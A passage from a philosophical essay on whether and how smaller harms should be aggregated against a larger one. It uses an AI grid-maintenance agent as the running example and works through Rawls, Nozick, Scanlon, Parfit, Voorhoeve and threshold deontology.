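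When an electricity company's software chooses between two ways of doing tonight's maintenance, its decision is very unlike a constitution. Someone could reply that the electricity supply is an institution on which people's prospects depend, and Rawls admitted that his notion of the basic structure was somewhat vague. That reply might cover the grid's general rules, such as which households have a guaranteed supply, but it is much harder to apply it to every job the agent schedules.

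Suppose a designer borrows the worst-off rule from Rawls anyway. The four questions then have fairly clear answers.

The rule stops any number of small harms from outweighing a large one, but it also stops any number of harms that are nearly as large from doing so. If option A would harm one person by 100 units and option B would harm each of 10,000 others by 99, the rule selects B, with a total harm of 990,000. Few people who would accept some flickers to spare the patient an outage would accept that result.

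It isn't a limit of either kind, because it ranks the options without setting a maximum amount of harm. The closest thing to a fixed limit in Rawls is his protection of basic liberties, which he placed beyond "the calculus of social interests." That protection depends on the kind of loss, such as losing freedom of conscience, which a harm score of 20 doesn't identify. His concern for the worst off is also about whole lives, not who loses most tonight.

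Rawls's principles assess how institutions distribute benefits and burdens overall, so they apply both to a household that the power grid never reaches and to one that it cuts off. They therefore give little guidance on whether an agent should be more reluctant to cause a harm than to leave one in place.

When every option is bad, the rule still works, as in the earlier choice between harms of 100 and 30.

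Rawls also described a way to defend a strict limit without rejecting aggregation, though he did not adopt it. Utilitarians can treat the ordinary rules of justice as precepts to follow almost always, because experience shows that this produces more total welfare in the long run. A designer could defend a per-person limit in the same way, perhaps because an agent's estimates of thousands of tiny harms are unreliable and the errors add up. This defense would depend on evidence that the limit reduces total harm, and someone with evidence of an exception would have a reason to break it.

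### Nozick's side constraints

Nozick applied the idea of separateness to individual acts. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked why people may not sacrifice one person for the greater social good, given that each of us accepts some harm for our own greater good. He answered that there is no social entity that bears the sacrifice and enjoys the benefit, only individual people. Sacrificing one of them for the others' sake "uses him and benefits the others. Nothing more." The person sacrificed has only one life and gets nothing in it that makes up for the loss.

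According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the rights Nozick defends constrain individuals and groups as well as political and legal institutions. His view can therefore apply to tonight's maintenance job in a way that Rawls's cannot.

Nozick treated these rights as constraints on how an agent may act, rather than as part of the agent's goal. If a mob were about to kill and burn its way through part of a town, and would calm down only if the authorities punished a man they knew to be innocent, someone whose goal was to minimize rights violations would punish him. Nozick called this position a "utilitarianism of rights" because it keeps the structure of utilitarianism and changes only what goes into the total. On his own view, the man's right limits what the authorities may do, even if respecting it leads to more violations by other people.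 An agent following his view rules out every act that violates the constraints and then, if it has a goal, pursues it as well as possible with the acts that remain.

Engineers would call this constrained optimization, and a fixed limit has the same form. Nozick noticed the connection himself. In a footnote, he mentioned mathematical methods that replace a constraint with a penalty added to the goal, and he considered giving an agent's own violations an infinite negative weight. He thought this was a gimmick that should not make a constraint count as a goal.

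Nozick's constraints resemble a fixed harm limit only in form, because they concern how one person treats another, while the limit concerns how much harm somebody suffers. He summed up the injunction as "Don't use people in specified ways," which a small harm may violate even when a much larger one does not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives two cases that help show whether an act uses someone. In one, a doctor kills someone because five patients need that person's organs to survive. In the other, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. The five would still survive if the side track were empty, so a bystander who turns the trolley does not use the one worker to save them.

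By this test, option A does not use the patient, because the maintenance would go just as smoothly if nobody lived in the house. Likewise, the self-driving car that soaks pedestrians would arrive just as soon if the pavement were empty. An agent's plan generally doesn't need its side effects. The encyclopedia entry points out that anyone whose only constraint is a ban on using people must rely on consequentialist rules to explain why other harms are wrong. In the grid example, those rules could lead the agent to decide by the total again, and so to choose option A.

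Nozick's constraints go beyond this because they rule out aggression, and the rights behind them might include contractual rights. Suppose the patient's contract guarantees uninterrupted power. Option A breaks that guarantee, but if everyone has the same contract, option B breaks 10,000 of them. If the contract instead allows interruptions for maintenance, neither option breaks it. In both cases, the harm figures of 100 and 0.05 don't affect whether a contract is broken.

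A designer who wants to get a limit of 20 from this kind of theory has to add the premise that causing anyone a harm greater than 20 is itself an impermissible way to treat a person. That premise could be true, but it would need its own defence, including an explanation of why severity, rather than purpose, consent or entitlement, determines what is impermissible.

### Harm the agent causes and harm it allows

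Much of the case against aggregation comes from examples about whom to rescue. Whether it also applies to harms an agent causes as side effects depends on whether causing harm differs morally from allowing it.

James Rachels argued that the difference between doing harm and allowing it doesn't matter morally in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes his two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own young cousin the same way, but finds him already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Most people struggle to see how Jones behaved any better than Smith.

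Warren Quinn replied that the distinction between causing and allowing harm is about what it takes to justify an act, and that two unjustified acts can be equally bad. He noted that your right to keep the police out of your home is easier to override than your right to keep other citizens out, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than one by a citizen. Similarly, Quinn thought it takes much stronger reasons to justify causing a harm than allowing one. Kamm supports the distinction with a trolley case that has five people on each track. If causing and allowing harm were morally the same, a bystander would be permitted to turn the trolley, but it seems clear that the bystander must leave it alone.

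Rescue arguments need only a modest extra premise, that causing a harm is at least as hard to justify as failing to prevent it. Suppose we should let any number of people have headaches rather than let one person die. Given the premise, we may not kill that person to prevent the headaches. Even consequentialists, who think that causing and allowing harm are equally hard to justify, can accept this step. The inference fails only in the opposite direction, when we conclude that we may kill someone because we may let them die. Tomlin warned against that inference.

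In the original grid example, however, the agent causes harm whichever option it takes. It resembles the driver in Foot's trolley example, who must run over either one person or five. The 10,000 residents have the same kind of right against the agent as the patient does, so the distinction between causing and allowing doesn't favour either option.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm matters when the agent can leave the job undone. Suppose the maintenance would harm the patient by 30, and skipping it would let an old line fail, harming someone else by 30. If both people were waiting for rescue, tossing a coin might be fair. On Quinn's view, the agent should leave the line alone, and a limit of 20 on the harm it causes would also rule out the maintenance. But with only this limit, the agent would have to let the line fail even if that harmed a thousand people by 30 each.

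Whether a harm would have happened without the agent is a natural but unreliable test of whether the agent caused it or merely allowed it. In Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample, an SS officer, Franz, tortures someone to death, but a colleague would have done it in the same way and at the same time if Franz had stayed at home. The test implies that Franz merely allowed the death, which is absurd. It would also measure an AI agent's harm as zero if the agent cut the patient's power when a backup system would have cut it anyway.

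Some philosophers also count certain withdrawals of help as allowing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology gives the example of medical staff disconnecting life support that they themselves had attached. To qualify, the act must remove only a protection that the agent had provided, and it must return the person to a morally appropriate baseline. An electricity company could try to describe option A as such a withdrawal, since it supplies the power. But the patient pays for that power and depends on it, so a house without electricity is hard to defend as the appropriate baseline. The choice of baseline can therefore decide whether a harm limit written into an agent's objective applies at all.

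### Constraints that give way when enough is at stake

A constraint with no exceptions can lead to disaster. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, often discuss a hidden nuclear device that will kill a great many people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Some of them accept that the torture would still be wrong. Nozick wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether his constraints give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror." He felt some pressure to relax them, though. He asked whether we could inflict slight discomfort on one person to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering, and he noted that a constraint may not seem absolute when we could spare people such suffering.

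Threshold deontology is an attempt to keep constraints without accepting such disasters. On this view, a constraint holds even when breaking it would do more good, but only up to a point, beyond which whether an act is permissible depends on its consequences. Someone might hold, for example, that torturing an innocent person is wrong if it would save two lives but permissible if it would save a thousand.

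Suppose a designer adds an exception of this kind to a limit of 20, so that the agent may exceed the limit only if staying within it would cause a total harm of more than 10,000 to other people. With 10,000 flickers, option B causes a total harm of only 500, so the agent spares the patient. At 200,000 flickers, the total reaches 10,000, and one more flicker permits the agent to cut the patient off, so the exception brings back the adding up of harms across people that the limit was meant to exclude.

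In some versions, the threshold slides with the seriousness of the wrong. Suppose the agent may cause a harm of h only if this spares other people a total of more than 100 times h. The threshold is then 10,000 for a harm of 100, and 3,000 for a harm of 30. But an agent that counted every harm above the limit 100 times and then compared totals would behave the same way in these cases. The encyclopedia entry cites the economist Amartya Sen for the possibility that sliding thresholds always match some weighted form of consequentialism. A designer who writes a limit as a large but finite penalty has set something close to a threshold, perhaps without meaning to.

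Critics also ask why the threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. Larry Alexander added that if the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it may be permissible to pull one more person into danger, because that makes it permissible to kill an innocent person and save everyone else. An agent could run into this problem without any ill will. If it is allowed to delay a job until 200,001 people would see the flicker, delaying makes the cheaper option permissible.

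A designer can avoid part of this by restricting which harms count towards the threshold. A thousand deaths might then override the limit on harming the patient, but no number of flickers could. The designer would still have to decide which harms count, and the idea of a side constraint doesn't show where to draw that line.

### What rule an agent could take from Nozick

While one of Nozick's constraints holds, neither five deaths nor any number of small harms can outweigh it, because the agent never adds harms up. The constraint covers only harms that violate somebody's rights, so if option A turns out not to violate any, the theory doesn't protect the patient.

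The constraint doesn't change with what other people stand to lose. If a designer adds the premise about severity, the result is a fixed limit. Nozick's argument then supports treating that limit as a constraint rather than as one consideration among others, but the number needs a separate justification.

On the third question, Nozick's answer is almost the reverse of Rawls's. His constraints cover what an agent does to people, including through side effects, but don't require the agent to help anyone. He describes a consistent view of rights on which failing to give people things they badly need does not violate their rights. So if a storm has cut off power to both the patient and the other residents, the constraints don't determine whose power the agent should restore first.

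When every available action exceeds the limit, an agent that can safely stop may do so, since these constraints only forbid actions. The grid agent may not be able to stop safely. If it already controls the flow of power and must disconnect one of two homes, causing a harm of either 100 or 30, both choices violate the constraint. Choosing the harm of 30 because it is the smaller violation would be a step towards the utilitarianism of rights that Nozick rejected. It also requires comparing what the two people would lose, which a list of forbidden acts does not do.

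## Comparing people one at a time: Scanlon's transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon's theory starts from a comparison between what one person and another would lose, which Nozick's constraints leave out. He set out the theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where the transmitter room case appears on page 235. Munoz-Dardé quotes the case in full.

A piece of electrical equipment has landed on Jones's arm in a television station's transmitter room. His hand is mashed, and he is receiving "extremely painful electrical shocks." Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. Many people are watching a World Cup match, which has an hour left. Jones's injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait until the match ends, but he will suffer another hour of severe pain. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him now, however many people are watching.

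### How the number of viewers drops out

Scanlon's theory, contractualism, concerns what people can justify to one another. An act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject each principle that would permit it. A principle is a general rule about which reasons justify acting in a certain way. One possible principle would let rescuers leave a person in agony for an hour so that others can watch a match without interruption, while another would require them to turn off the transmitter.

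People may object to a principle only on their own behalf. Jones can object to the first principle because it leaves him in agony. A viewer can object to the second because she will miss fifteen minutes of football, but she can't add that a hundred million other people will miss them too, because those losses don't happen to her. Parfit calls this the Individualist Restriction in *Improving Scanlon’s Contractualism*.

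Having an objection to a principle isn't enough to make rejecting it reasonable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if a principle burdens me but every alternative would burden somebody else more, I should withdraw my objection. No individual viewer would lose as much as Jones would, so each viewer has to withdraw her objection and Jones can keep his.

The theory therefore compares the strongest objection on each side. If every viewer loses the same amount, v, from the interruption, the strongest objection among the viewers is v, whether there are ten of them or a hundred million. The total loss for n viewers, n × v, grows with the size of the audience, but Scanlon gave the total no weight because "there is no individual who enjoys these benefits."

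Unlike Rawls, Scanlon uses no veil of ignorance, so Jones knows that he is Jones. Likewise, the patient in the grid example objects as the person who will lose power, not as someone with a small chance of losing it, so the agent should choose option B.

### Changing the case

Suppose that an hour of shocks harms Jones by 100 and the interruption harms each viewer by 0.05, the same figures as for the patient and the flickers. The table shows what happens when either figure changes. The fixed limit of 20 applies to any harm that results from the rescuers' choice.

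| | Harm to Jones if rescuers wait | Harm to each viewer if they don't | One-to-one comparison | Fixed limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 100 | 0.05 | Rescue now | Rescue now |
| Jones has a bad ache | 19 | 0.05 | Rescue now | Permits either |
| Jones feels a faint tingle | 0.02 | 0.05 | Wait | Permits either |
| Each viewer would suffer more than Jones | 100 | 150 | Wait | Forbids both |

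If Jones felt only a tingle, most people would presumably let the match finish. The fixed limit allows that, but it also allows the rescuers to leave him with a bad ache for the sake of fifteen minutes of football.

In the last row, turning off the transmitter would give every viewer shocks worse than Jones's. His pain is the same, but he can no longer insist on being rescued, because each viewer has a stronger objection than he does. How much harm the rescuers may leave him with therefore depends on what any one viewer would otherwise suffer. Anything above 0.05 is too much in the original case, but even 100 is acceptable here. This limit is relative, and a designer could not derive the number 20 from the case.

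Parfit mentions Scanlon's suggestion that numbers do count when one burden is not much smaller than another. This qualification puts the two kinds of limit in conflict. If Jones would suffer 21 and each of a million viewers 19, the fixed limit protects Jones, but on the qualified view the viewers' combined harms could outweigh his. Scanlon's book only briefly discusses how close the harms must be.

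Next, suppose the station causes the shocks, because its engineers can keep the match on air only by running a current through Jones's arm. (The original case may not be a pure rescue either, since the station presumably runs the equipment that is hurting him.) The figures are still 100 and 0.05, but Jones's objection seems stronger. The encyclopedia's entry on contractualism argues that torture is morally much worse than similar injuries from a lightning strike, because another person causes the suffering.

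Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, gives a further reason. People want security, meaning justified confidence that others won't treat them in certain ways, and this counts in addition to the harm done on any one occasion. He applies this to Parfit's example in which Grey could give White an organ. Grey would lose a few years of life and White would gain many more, so if nothing else mattered, Grey would have to give it up. But everyone has reason to want secure possession of their organs. A right to demand other people's organs would also be worth less than it seems, because somebody who needed the organ more could then demand it from White.

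So if the engineers are running the current through his arm, Jones may be able to object even when each viewer would otherwise suffer somewhat more than he does. Scanlon's theory doesn't settle how much more. In the grid example, people on both sides have this extra reason to object, since the agent causes the harm whichever option it takes.

A commenter on Bertram's blog post about the case explained the verdict differently, saying that the rescuers would spare Jones a harm while the viewers would only miss a benefit. This can't be the whole explanation. If switching off the transmitter gave each viewer a tiny static shock, they would suffer a harm, and it would still seem wrong to leave Jones where he is. A defender of option B needs the verdict to hold even when the many suffer small harms, because a flicker takes away something the residents already have.

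### Parfit's reply

In *Justifiability to each person*, Parfit (2003) argued that Scanlon should keep contractualism but drop the Individualist Restriction. Parfit agreed that utilitarians reach an unacceptable conclusion about Jones. He thought they were right to count people but wrong to ignore how benefits and burdens are distributed.

In a later talk on the same theme, Parfit makes the point with a patient called Jack. Jack and several other people are 25 and have conditions that will shorten their lives. In one version, Jack will die at 30 and the others at 70, and doctors can give either Jack 40 more years or each of the others 5 more years. Parfit finds it fairly plausible that the doctors should treat Jack rather than eight, twelve or twenty of the others, but not that they should treat him no matter how many others they could treat instead.

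In another version, everyone will die at 30. The doctors can let Jack alone live to 70, or let everybody, including Jack, live to 35. Jack still has far more at stake than anyone else, so the one-to-one comparison favours him even against a million people. Parfit calls that conclusion clearly false. He infers that we favoured Jack in the first version because he would otherwise have been much worse off than the others, not because his benefit was larger.

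Parfit therefore wants people to be able to object on behalf of a group, with stronger claims for those who are worse off. Jones would still usually win, since an hour of agony leaves him much worse off than someone who misses part of a match. But a large enough audience could outweigh him. If his harm is 100 and each viewer's is 0.05, then for him to win against a hundred million viewers, each unit of his harm would have to count more than 50,000 times as much as each unit of theirs.

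A defender of Parfit could accept that some enormous audience would outweigh Jones, and add that nobody can picture the difference between a hundred million people and a hundred billion. That is a fair reason to distrust our intuitions about such numbers. But a designer who accepts that a large enough audience would outweigh Jones should build a weighted penalty, because that view doesn't support a limit that holds however many people would benefit.

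The second version of Jack's case is a weaker objection to a harm limit than to Scanlon's theory. The encyclopedia describes a similar case from Parfit, in which Blue and many other people each face 100 days of pain. We can spare Blue all 100 days, or spare everybody, including Blue, 10 days. Blue would suffer 90 more days under the second option, while each of the others would suffer only 10 more under the first. Comparing those differences favours sparing Blue all 100 days.

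A harm limit instead measures each person against a baseline. If the baseline is a life without this pain, sparing Blue leaves each of the others with 100 days of harm, while sparing everybody a little leaves nobody with more than 90. Minimizing the largest harm therefore gives the answer Parfit wants. The two ways of measuring agree in the grid example only because each option leaves the people on the other side unharmed.

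Parfit had another argument against ignoring tiny benefits. Suppose we ought to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. If we made this choice once for every member of a community of just over a million people, each would gain a year. But if we had given everyone else the minute every time, each would have gained about two years, because a year contains roughly half a million minutes.

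The grid figures work the same way. If each of the 10,001 residents took one turn as the person facing the outage, an agent that always chose option B would give each of them 10,000 flickers, a total harm of 500, while one that always chose A would give each a single outage, a harm of 100.

Scanlon can agree that A is the better rule there without adding up harms to different people. He judges principles by their general effects, including how the effects of many acts can accumulate in one person's life, and every resident would have reason to reject a principle that left them 400 units worse off. On an ordinary grid, however, the same few households depend on medical equipment every night, so they would bear the outages while everyone else avoided the flickers.

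### Doubts about the verdict

Bertram, writing during the 2006 World Cup, thought the example fails as an appeal to commonly held convictions. He offered no survey, and most of the replies to his post were jokes. But one reply raised the serious problem that rescuers could never know Jones's injury won't get worse, since the shocks might trigger a heart condition. Readers who want to free him at once may be responding partly to that danger, even though Scanlon excluded it. An AI agent deciding whether to cut off a patient would face a real risk of this kind.

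Munoz-Dardé compares this case with one in which intuition favors the many. In it, a disease will kill one in every hundred million people in their mid-teens, and we are certain to find a cure if we redirect all spending on education, the arts and the humanities to research. Each teenager who would die has much more at stake than any single student, so a strict one-to-one comparison seems to require us to close the schools, but many people don't think we should.

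Munoz-Dardé accepts that losing an education is much worse than missing part of a football match. She concludes that how much each person can reasonably claim from others is what matters, and that neither the numbers alone nor the ratio between the two sides explains our reactions. If she is right, the verdict about Jones may be correct but a poor guide to other cases with the same ratio. The example counts against a general rule that the person with the most to lose always comes first, but not against a limit on the harm an agent causes, because nobody gives the teenagers the disease.

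Keeping the verdict about Jones may also limit the cases a theory can handle. Van Gils argues in a thesis that views built on the relevance of smaller harms can justify the verdict, but that they work only when no more than two groups have competing claims. Van Gils would give up the intuition about Jones in favour of a theory that applies to any number of groups. A grid agent will often have more than two groups to consider, so this problem matters in practice for its designer.

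### Keeping objections individual

*In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé 2019) opposes Parfit's remedy. It argues that if contractualism is appealing because we can justify our conduct to each person, letting people pool their objections gives up that appeal. Munoz-Dardé thinks the example of Jones shows that some ways of adding up small harms are counterintuitive, but not that numbers never matter.

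She suggests that those who feel we must save the larger group could explain this by a separate value, which she calls "lumpen humanity". Perhaps the sheer volume of human life matters to us, as the beauty of a mountain does. This value wouldn't strengthen anyone's objection and couldn't override one. It would matter only when the individual claims on each side balance. Jones's claim is stronger than any viewer's, so the rescuers should free him whatever the size of the audience. If an agent had to cut off either one patient or two, with equal harm to each, the value could be a reason to cut off one.

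This preserves the verdict about Jones, but it doesn't help when claims are nearly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on Parfit's 2003 article, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The single person has slightly more to lose, so the claims don't balance and the million are left to suffer. A contractualist can reply that both fates are equally objectionable to the people who face them, and then use the numbers to break the tie. That seems plausible to me as a description of how people would react, but a day of agony is a serious harm in itself, and treating it as nothing needs a justification.

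### Scanlon's change of mind

In his 2025 paper, Scanlon says it was a mistake to compare only the strongest reason on each side. Contractualism is supposed to take everybody's reasons into account, and that comparison leaves most of them out. His earlier tie-breaking argument was an attempt to include the rest.

He now holds that people still need a reason of their own to reject a principle, and can't add other people's reasons to it. But everyone's reasons help determine how much would be lost by rejecting the principle. Suppose a boat can reach either three people on one rock or four on another, and one of the four objects to a principle that lets the rescuer choose the three. Her companions' reasons offset those of the three people on the other rock. Nothing offsets her own reason to be saved, so the rescuer must go to the four.

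This creates a difficulty in Jones's case, because if the viewers' reasons can add up against his objection, a large enough audience might make it unreasonable. Scanlon answers that reasons add up only when they are relevant to the decision. The television company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and some may have paid for one, so it has made them something like a promise. A promise can lapse when breaking it is the only way to help someone in serious need. Jones's pain is serious enough that the company's obligation to each viewer lapses, which leaves no viewers' reasons to add up. Scanlon reaches the same verdict when nobody has promised the viewers anything.

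During routine maintenance, by contrast, the company still has obligations to its viewers, so it should schedule the work to interrupt as few of them as possible. The grid agent's job is similar. On this account, the agent should count flickers when it chooses between two times for a repair, as long as neither would seriously harm anyone, but not when avoiding them would mean cutting off the patient.

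Scanlon admits that he has no general account of relevance. Relevance depends on the size of the harms, the decision at issue, and the relationship between the people involved, and he regards it as broadly a moral question. An engineer therefore can't conclude from the figures 100 and 0.05 alone that the flickers don't count.

### What rule the theory supports

Under the 1998 theory, no number of small harms can outweigh a large one, but under the 2025 theory this holds only when the small harms are irrelevant. If they are relevant, enough of them could in principle offset the patient's objection, and a designer would need to know how many flickers are equivalent to one outage. Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general way to work that out.

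Both versions support a relative limit, so the agent has to examine the alternatives each time it acts. A designer might still argue for a fixed limit on grounds of security, since patients could rely on a published number. But if the agent refuses to do one person a harm of 21 and somebody else suffers 150 as a result, that second person could reasonably reject the rule. A fixed limit is easier to defend for an agent whose tasks can always wait without seriously hurting anyone.

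Contractualism applies to an agent's failures to help as well as to the harm it causes. Under Scanlon's Rescue Principle, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if we can do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice. An agent that stayed within its harm limit by doing nothing could therefore still act wrongly.

When every option exceeds the limit, we can still choose between them by comparing people one at a time. If one option would do somebody a harm of 100 and the other would do somebody else a harm of 30, the person facing 30 has to withdraw their objection. The philosopher Thomas Nagel doubts that this kind of comparison can always settle the choice. He argues that in a world as unequal as ours, every principle about aid may either require too much of the affluent or provide too little for the destitute, so that somebody could reasonably reject each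 one.

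## Deciding which smaller harms count against a larger one

Scanlon's account still needs a way to tell which harms are relevant to a decision, and defenders of limited aggregation have tried to supply one. They hold that smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one, but only in some cases. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, gives the example of a public health manager who can afford only one of two treatments. The manager can save a young adult from dying of appendicitis or prevent some number of other young adults from becoming paraplegic. Voorhoeve thinks the manager should prevent the paraplegia if the number is large enough, but should save the life if the alternative is to spare any number of people a mild headache lasting a day.

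Under the summed penalty, enough headaches can outweigh a death, while an agent following the worst-off rule saves the life in both cases. Some survey evidence suggests that many people share both of Voorhoeve's judgments, so a designer has reason to look for a rule that fits them.

### Harms too small to count

Frances Kamm proposed the Principle of Irrelevant Utilities. As Tomlin summarizes it, some gains and losses are too small to include in a decision when other people have much more at stake. In one of her cases, which resembles Doggett's case of Helga's finger, a rescuer can either save one person's life, or save a different person's life and also cure somebody's sore throat. Kamm judges that the sore throat shouldn't decide who lives, and that the rescuer should give both people an equal chance.

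Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, offer an explanation of why a sore throat should not decide which of two people to save from death. Without the sore throat, fairness calls for a coin toss, which gives each person a 50% chance of living. If the sore throat decides, one of them loses that chance. So a harm can break a tie between two deaths only if it is serious enough to count against a 50% chance of life. This also makes sense of Kamm's claim that some harms, such as paralysis in one leg, could break a tie between two deaths but could never outweigh a death, however many people faced them.

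To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a harm counts against a larger one only if it is at least a tenth as large, and that a 50% chance of avoiding a harm of 100 is worth 50. A harm must then reach 10 to count against a harm of 100, but only 5, a tenth of 50, to break a tie between two harms of 100. A flicker is a harm of 0.05, which is too small for either. So in the earlier case of two patients and a single flicker, the grid agent should still toss a coin.

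The explanation may not protect people in very large groups. If the agent could spare only one of 200 patients, a fair lottery would give each a chance worth just 0.5, and a flicker would be large enough to break the tie. Bourguignon and Mossé think this result may be plausible when the chances are tiny, but they note that others will think a fair chance of life matters a great deal, however small.

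Scanlon made a proposal like Kamm's on pages 239–240 of *What We Owe to Each Other*, shortly after the transmitter room case. If a lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to a greater one, we should consider how many people would suffer each. If it isn't, we should prevent the greater harm no matter how many people would suffer the lesser one.

Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, explains that an outweighed reason still has weight, while a "disabled" reason has none in that decision. An irrelevant harm gives only a disabled reason. A stranger's headache might be a reason to act when the alternative is saving someone's finger, but no reason when the alternative is saving a life. In an agent's code, this would be a test that excludes irrelevant harms before the agent adds up the rest.

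### Aggregate Relevant Claims

Voorhoeve gave the idea a more exact form in 2014 and named it Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if the agent can't satisfy them together.
3. A person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
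5. The agent should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, counting each according to its strength.

The third clause distinguishes this principle from the worst-off rule, because a fairly well-off person with a great deal to lose can have a stronger claim than a badly off person with little to lose.

The fourth clause needs a standard for "strong enough", and Voorhoeve bases it on how far people may favour themselves. Suppose someone is about to become paraplegic and a stranger is about to die, both from natural causes. The first person owns enough medicine to treat one of them. Giving it to the stranger would be admirable, but Voorhoeve thinks morality doesn't require it. If the first person were only about to have a headache, they would have to give the stranger the medicine.

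To decide which claims are relevant, the decision-maker imagines being each person in turn, caring about themselves as much as morality allows and about strangers only as much as it requires. A claim is relevant if the person who has it may put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Anyone with a headache would have to agree that the dying person comes first, but someone facing paraplegia would not. Comparing individuals one by one then doesn't settle whom to help, so Voorhoeve adds up the relevant claims on each side.

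This reasoning also provides an answer to the people who lose out. Steuwer's *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* argues roughly that you wouldn't have been allowed to spare yourself a headache by letting a stranger die, so you can't complain when I, who have no special concern for you, don't do so for you either.

A numerical example shows the link between self-preference and relevance. Suppose that people may give their own harm ten times the weight of a stranger's. Someone facing paralysis, a harm of 60, may treat it as 600 and put it ahead of a stranger's death, a harm of 100. Someone facing a headache, a harm of 1, may treat it as only 10 and has to give way. The relevance ratio, r, is the fraction of the larger harm that a smaller one must reach in order to count. Here r is 0.1, because the smallest harm that can match the stranger's 100 is 10. If people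 could give their own harm only twice the weight of a stranger's, r would be 0.5.

Voorhoeve gives no such figure, and the ratio might vary between harms. Perhaps I must accept a harm a tenth as bad as death to save a stranger's life, but needn't put up with a slight itch to spare the stranger a mild headache. A designer who uses one ratio for every harm is adding the assumption that it doesn't vary.

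In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar finds this connection between relevance and our duties to rescue people the most interesting part of Voorhoeve's proposal. It lets someone reject certain kinds of aggregation without accepting Scanlon's contractualism. Lazar also thinks that these duties can depend on numbers. A person might have to give up the chance to save both of their own legs if this would spare enough other people from losing one leg each, though nobody would have to give up their life to spare a multitude from headaches. Lazar writes that progress in AI has created a demand for formal versions of ethical theories.

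### Objections to the cut-off

John Halstead objected that we could adjust the two approaches, adding harms up and comparing people one at a time, in many ways to fit our judgments, and that Voorhoeve's adjustment looks ad hoc. Voorhoeve replies that judgments about cases and general principles can support each other. Our confident judgments about paraplegia and headaches are some evidence for the principle, which in turn explains why the two cases differ. He adds that the rationale assumes that comparing people one at a time has merit, and only identifies which departures from that method are especially serious. This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but it offers little to someone who sees no merit in the method.

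In *Still Lives for Headaches*, Schönherr (2017) argues that a permission to favour oneself doesn't extend to a third party, much as Parfit argued against Taurek. This objection casts doubt on the judgment that paralysis can count against death. A designer who aimed only to protect the patient from the flickers could accept the objection.

Another of Schönherr's objections is harder for the designer to concede. If I may not put my headache ahead of a stranger's life, it doesn't follow that a third party must give my headache no weight. The third party could weigh it in proportion to its size, or toss a heavily biased coin. In the grid case, a lottery in which each side's chance of being spared matched its share of the total harm would cut off the patient five times in six.

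Van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, replies that the test was meant only to sort claims into relevant and irrelevant ones, and that ignoring the irrelevant ones requires a separate argument. Van Gils suggests that people would agree to ignore them because such a rule is efficient, is easy to teach and settles disputes. But adding up the flickers would also settle the dispute. Voorhoeve's test explains why no single resident could insist on avoiding a flicker, but Schönherr seems right that it doesn't yet show why 10,000 residents couldn't do so together.

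The result also depends on how the decision-maker imagines other people's viewpoints. Voorhoeve's decision-maker takes them up one at a time, but *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* points out that Thomas Nagel, whose method Voorhoeve builds on, wanted the decision-maker to occupy all of them at once. On Nagel's version, if everyone counts their own harm ten times, the person facing paralysis compares their own claim of 600 with the dying person's claim of 1,000, which has also grown. Everyone agrees to save the life, and no number of people facing paralysis can outweigh it.

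On Nagel's reading, only harms at least as large as the dying person's would count against it. The required ratio rises from 0.1 to 1, and the principle comes close to the worst-off rule, except that it chooses between equal harms by how many people would suffer them. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* objects that Voorhoeve chose the other reading without defending it, though a great deal depends on the choice. The paper doesn't try to prove that Nagel's reading is right.

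### Where to draw the line

Any cut-off can look arbitrary. Dale Dorsey proposed a fixed one, where a harm that interferes with someone's major life projects is worse than any number of harms that don't. In Schönherr's counterexample, Bob wants to be a trombonist. In one outcome, the noise gives him headaches so bad that he has to take up the flute, his second choice. In the other, everyone in the world has headaches almost bad enough to disrupt their most important plans. Dorsey's view implies that Bob's outcome is worse, which seems absurd.

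Any fixed limit separates some harms that are almost equally bad, such as harms of 19 and 21 under a limit of 20. A relevance ratio avoids this problem, because two harms of nearly the same size always count against each other. But a ratio also creates a sharp cutoff. With a ratio of 0.1, eleven people who each face a harm of 10 outweigh one person who faces 100, but a billion people who each face 9.9 do not.

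Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, offers a version with a less abrupt cutoff. As Mann explains it, a claim's weight falls gradually as the competing claim gets stronger, until it reaches zero at the threshold. A headache might count for something against the loss of a whole finger, and for more against the loss of a fingertip. According to Steuwer, Victor Tadros's criticism of the self-preference test was an important reason for developing this view.

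The table compares the two versions when one person faces a harm of 100. For the gradual version, it gives a harm full weight if it equals the larger harm and no weight if it is a tenth as large, with the weight changing in a straight line between those points. The straight line is only an illustration.

| Harm to each of the others | Number needed to outweigh 100, with a sharp cut-off | Number needed, with a fading weight |
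|---|---|---|
| 9 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 11 | 10 | 819 |
| 30 | 4 | 16 |
| 60 | 2 | 4 |

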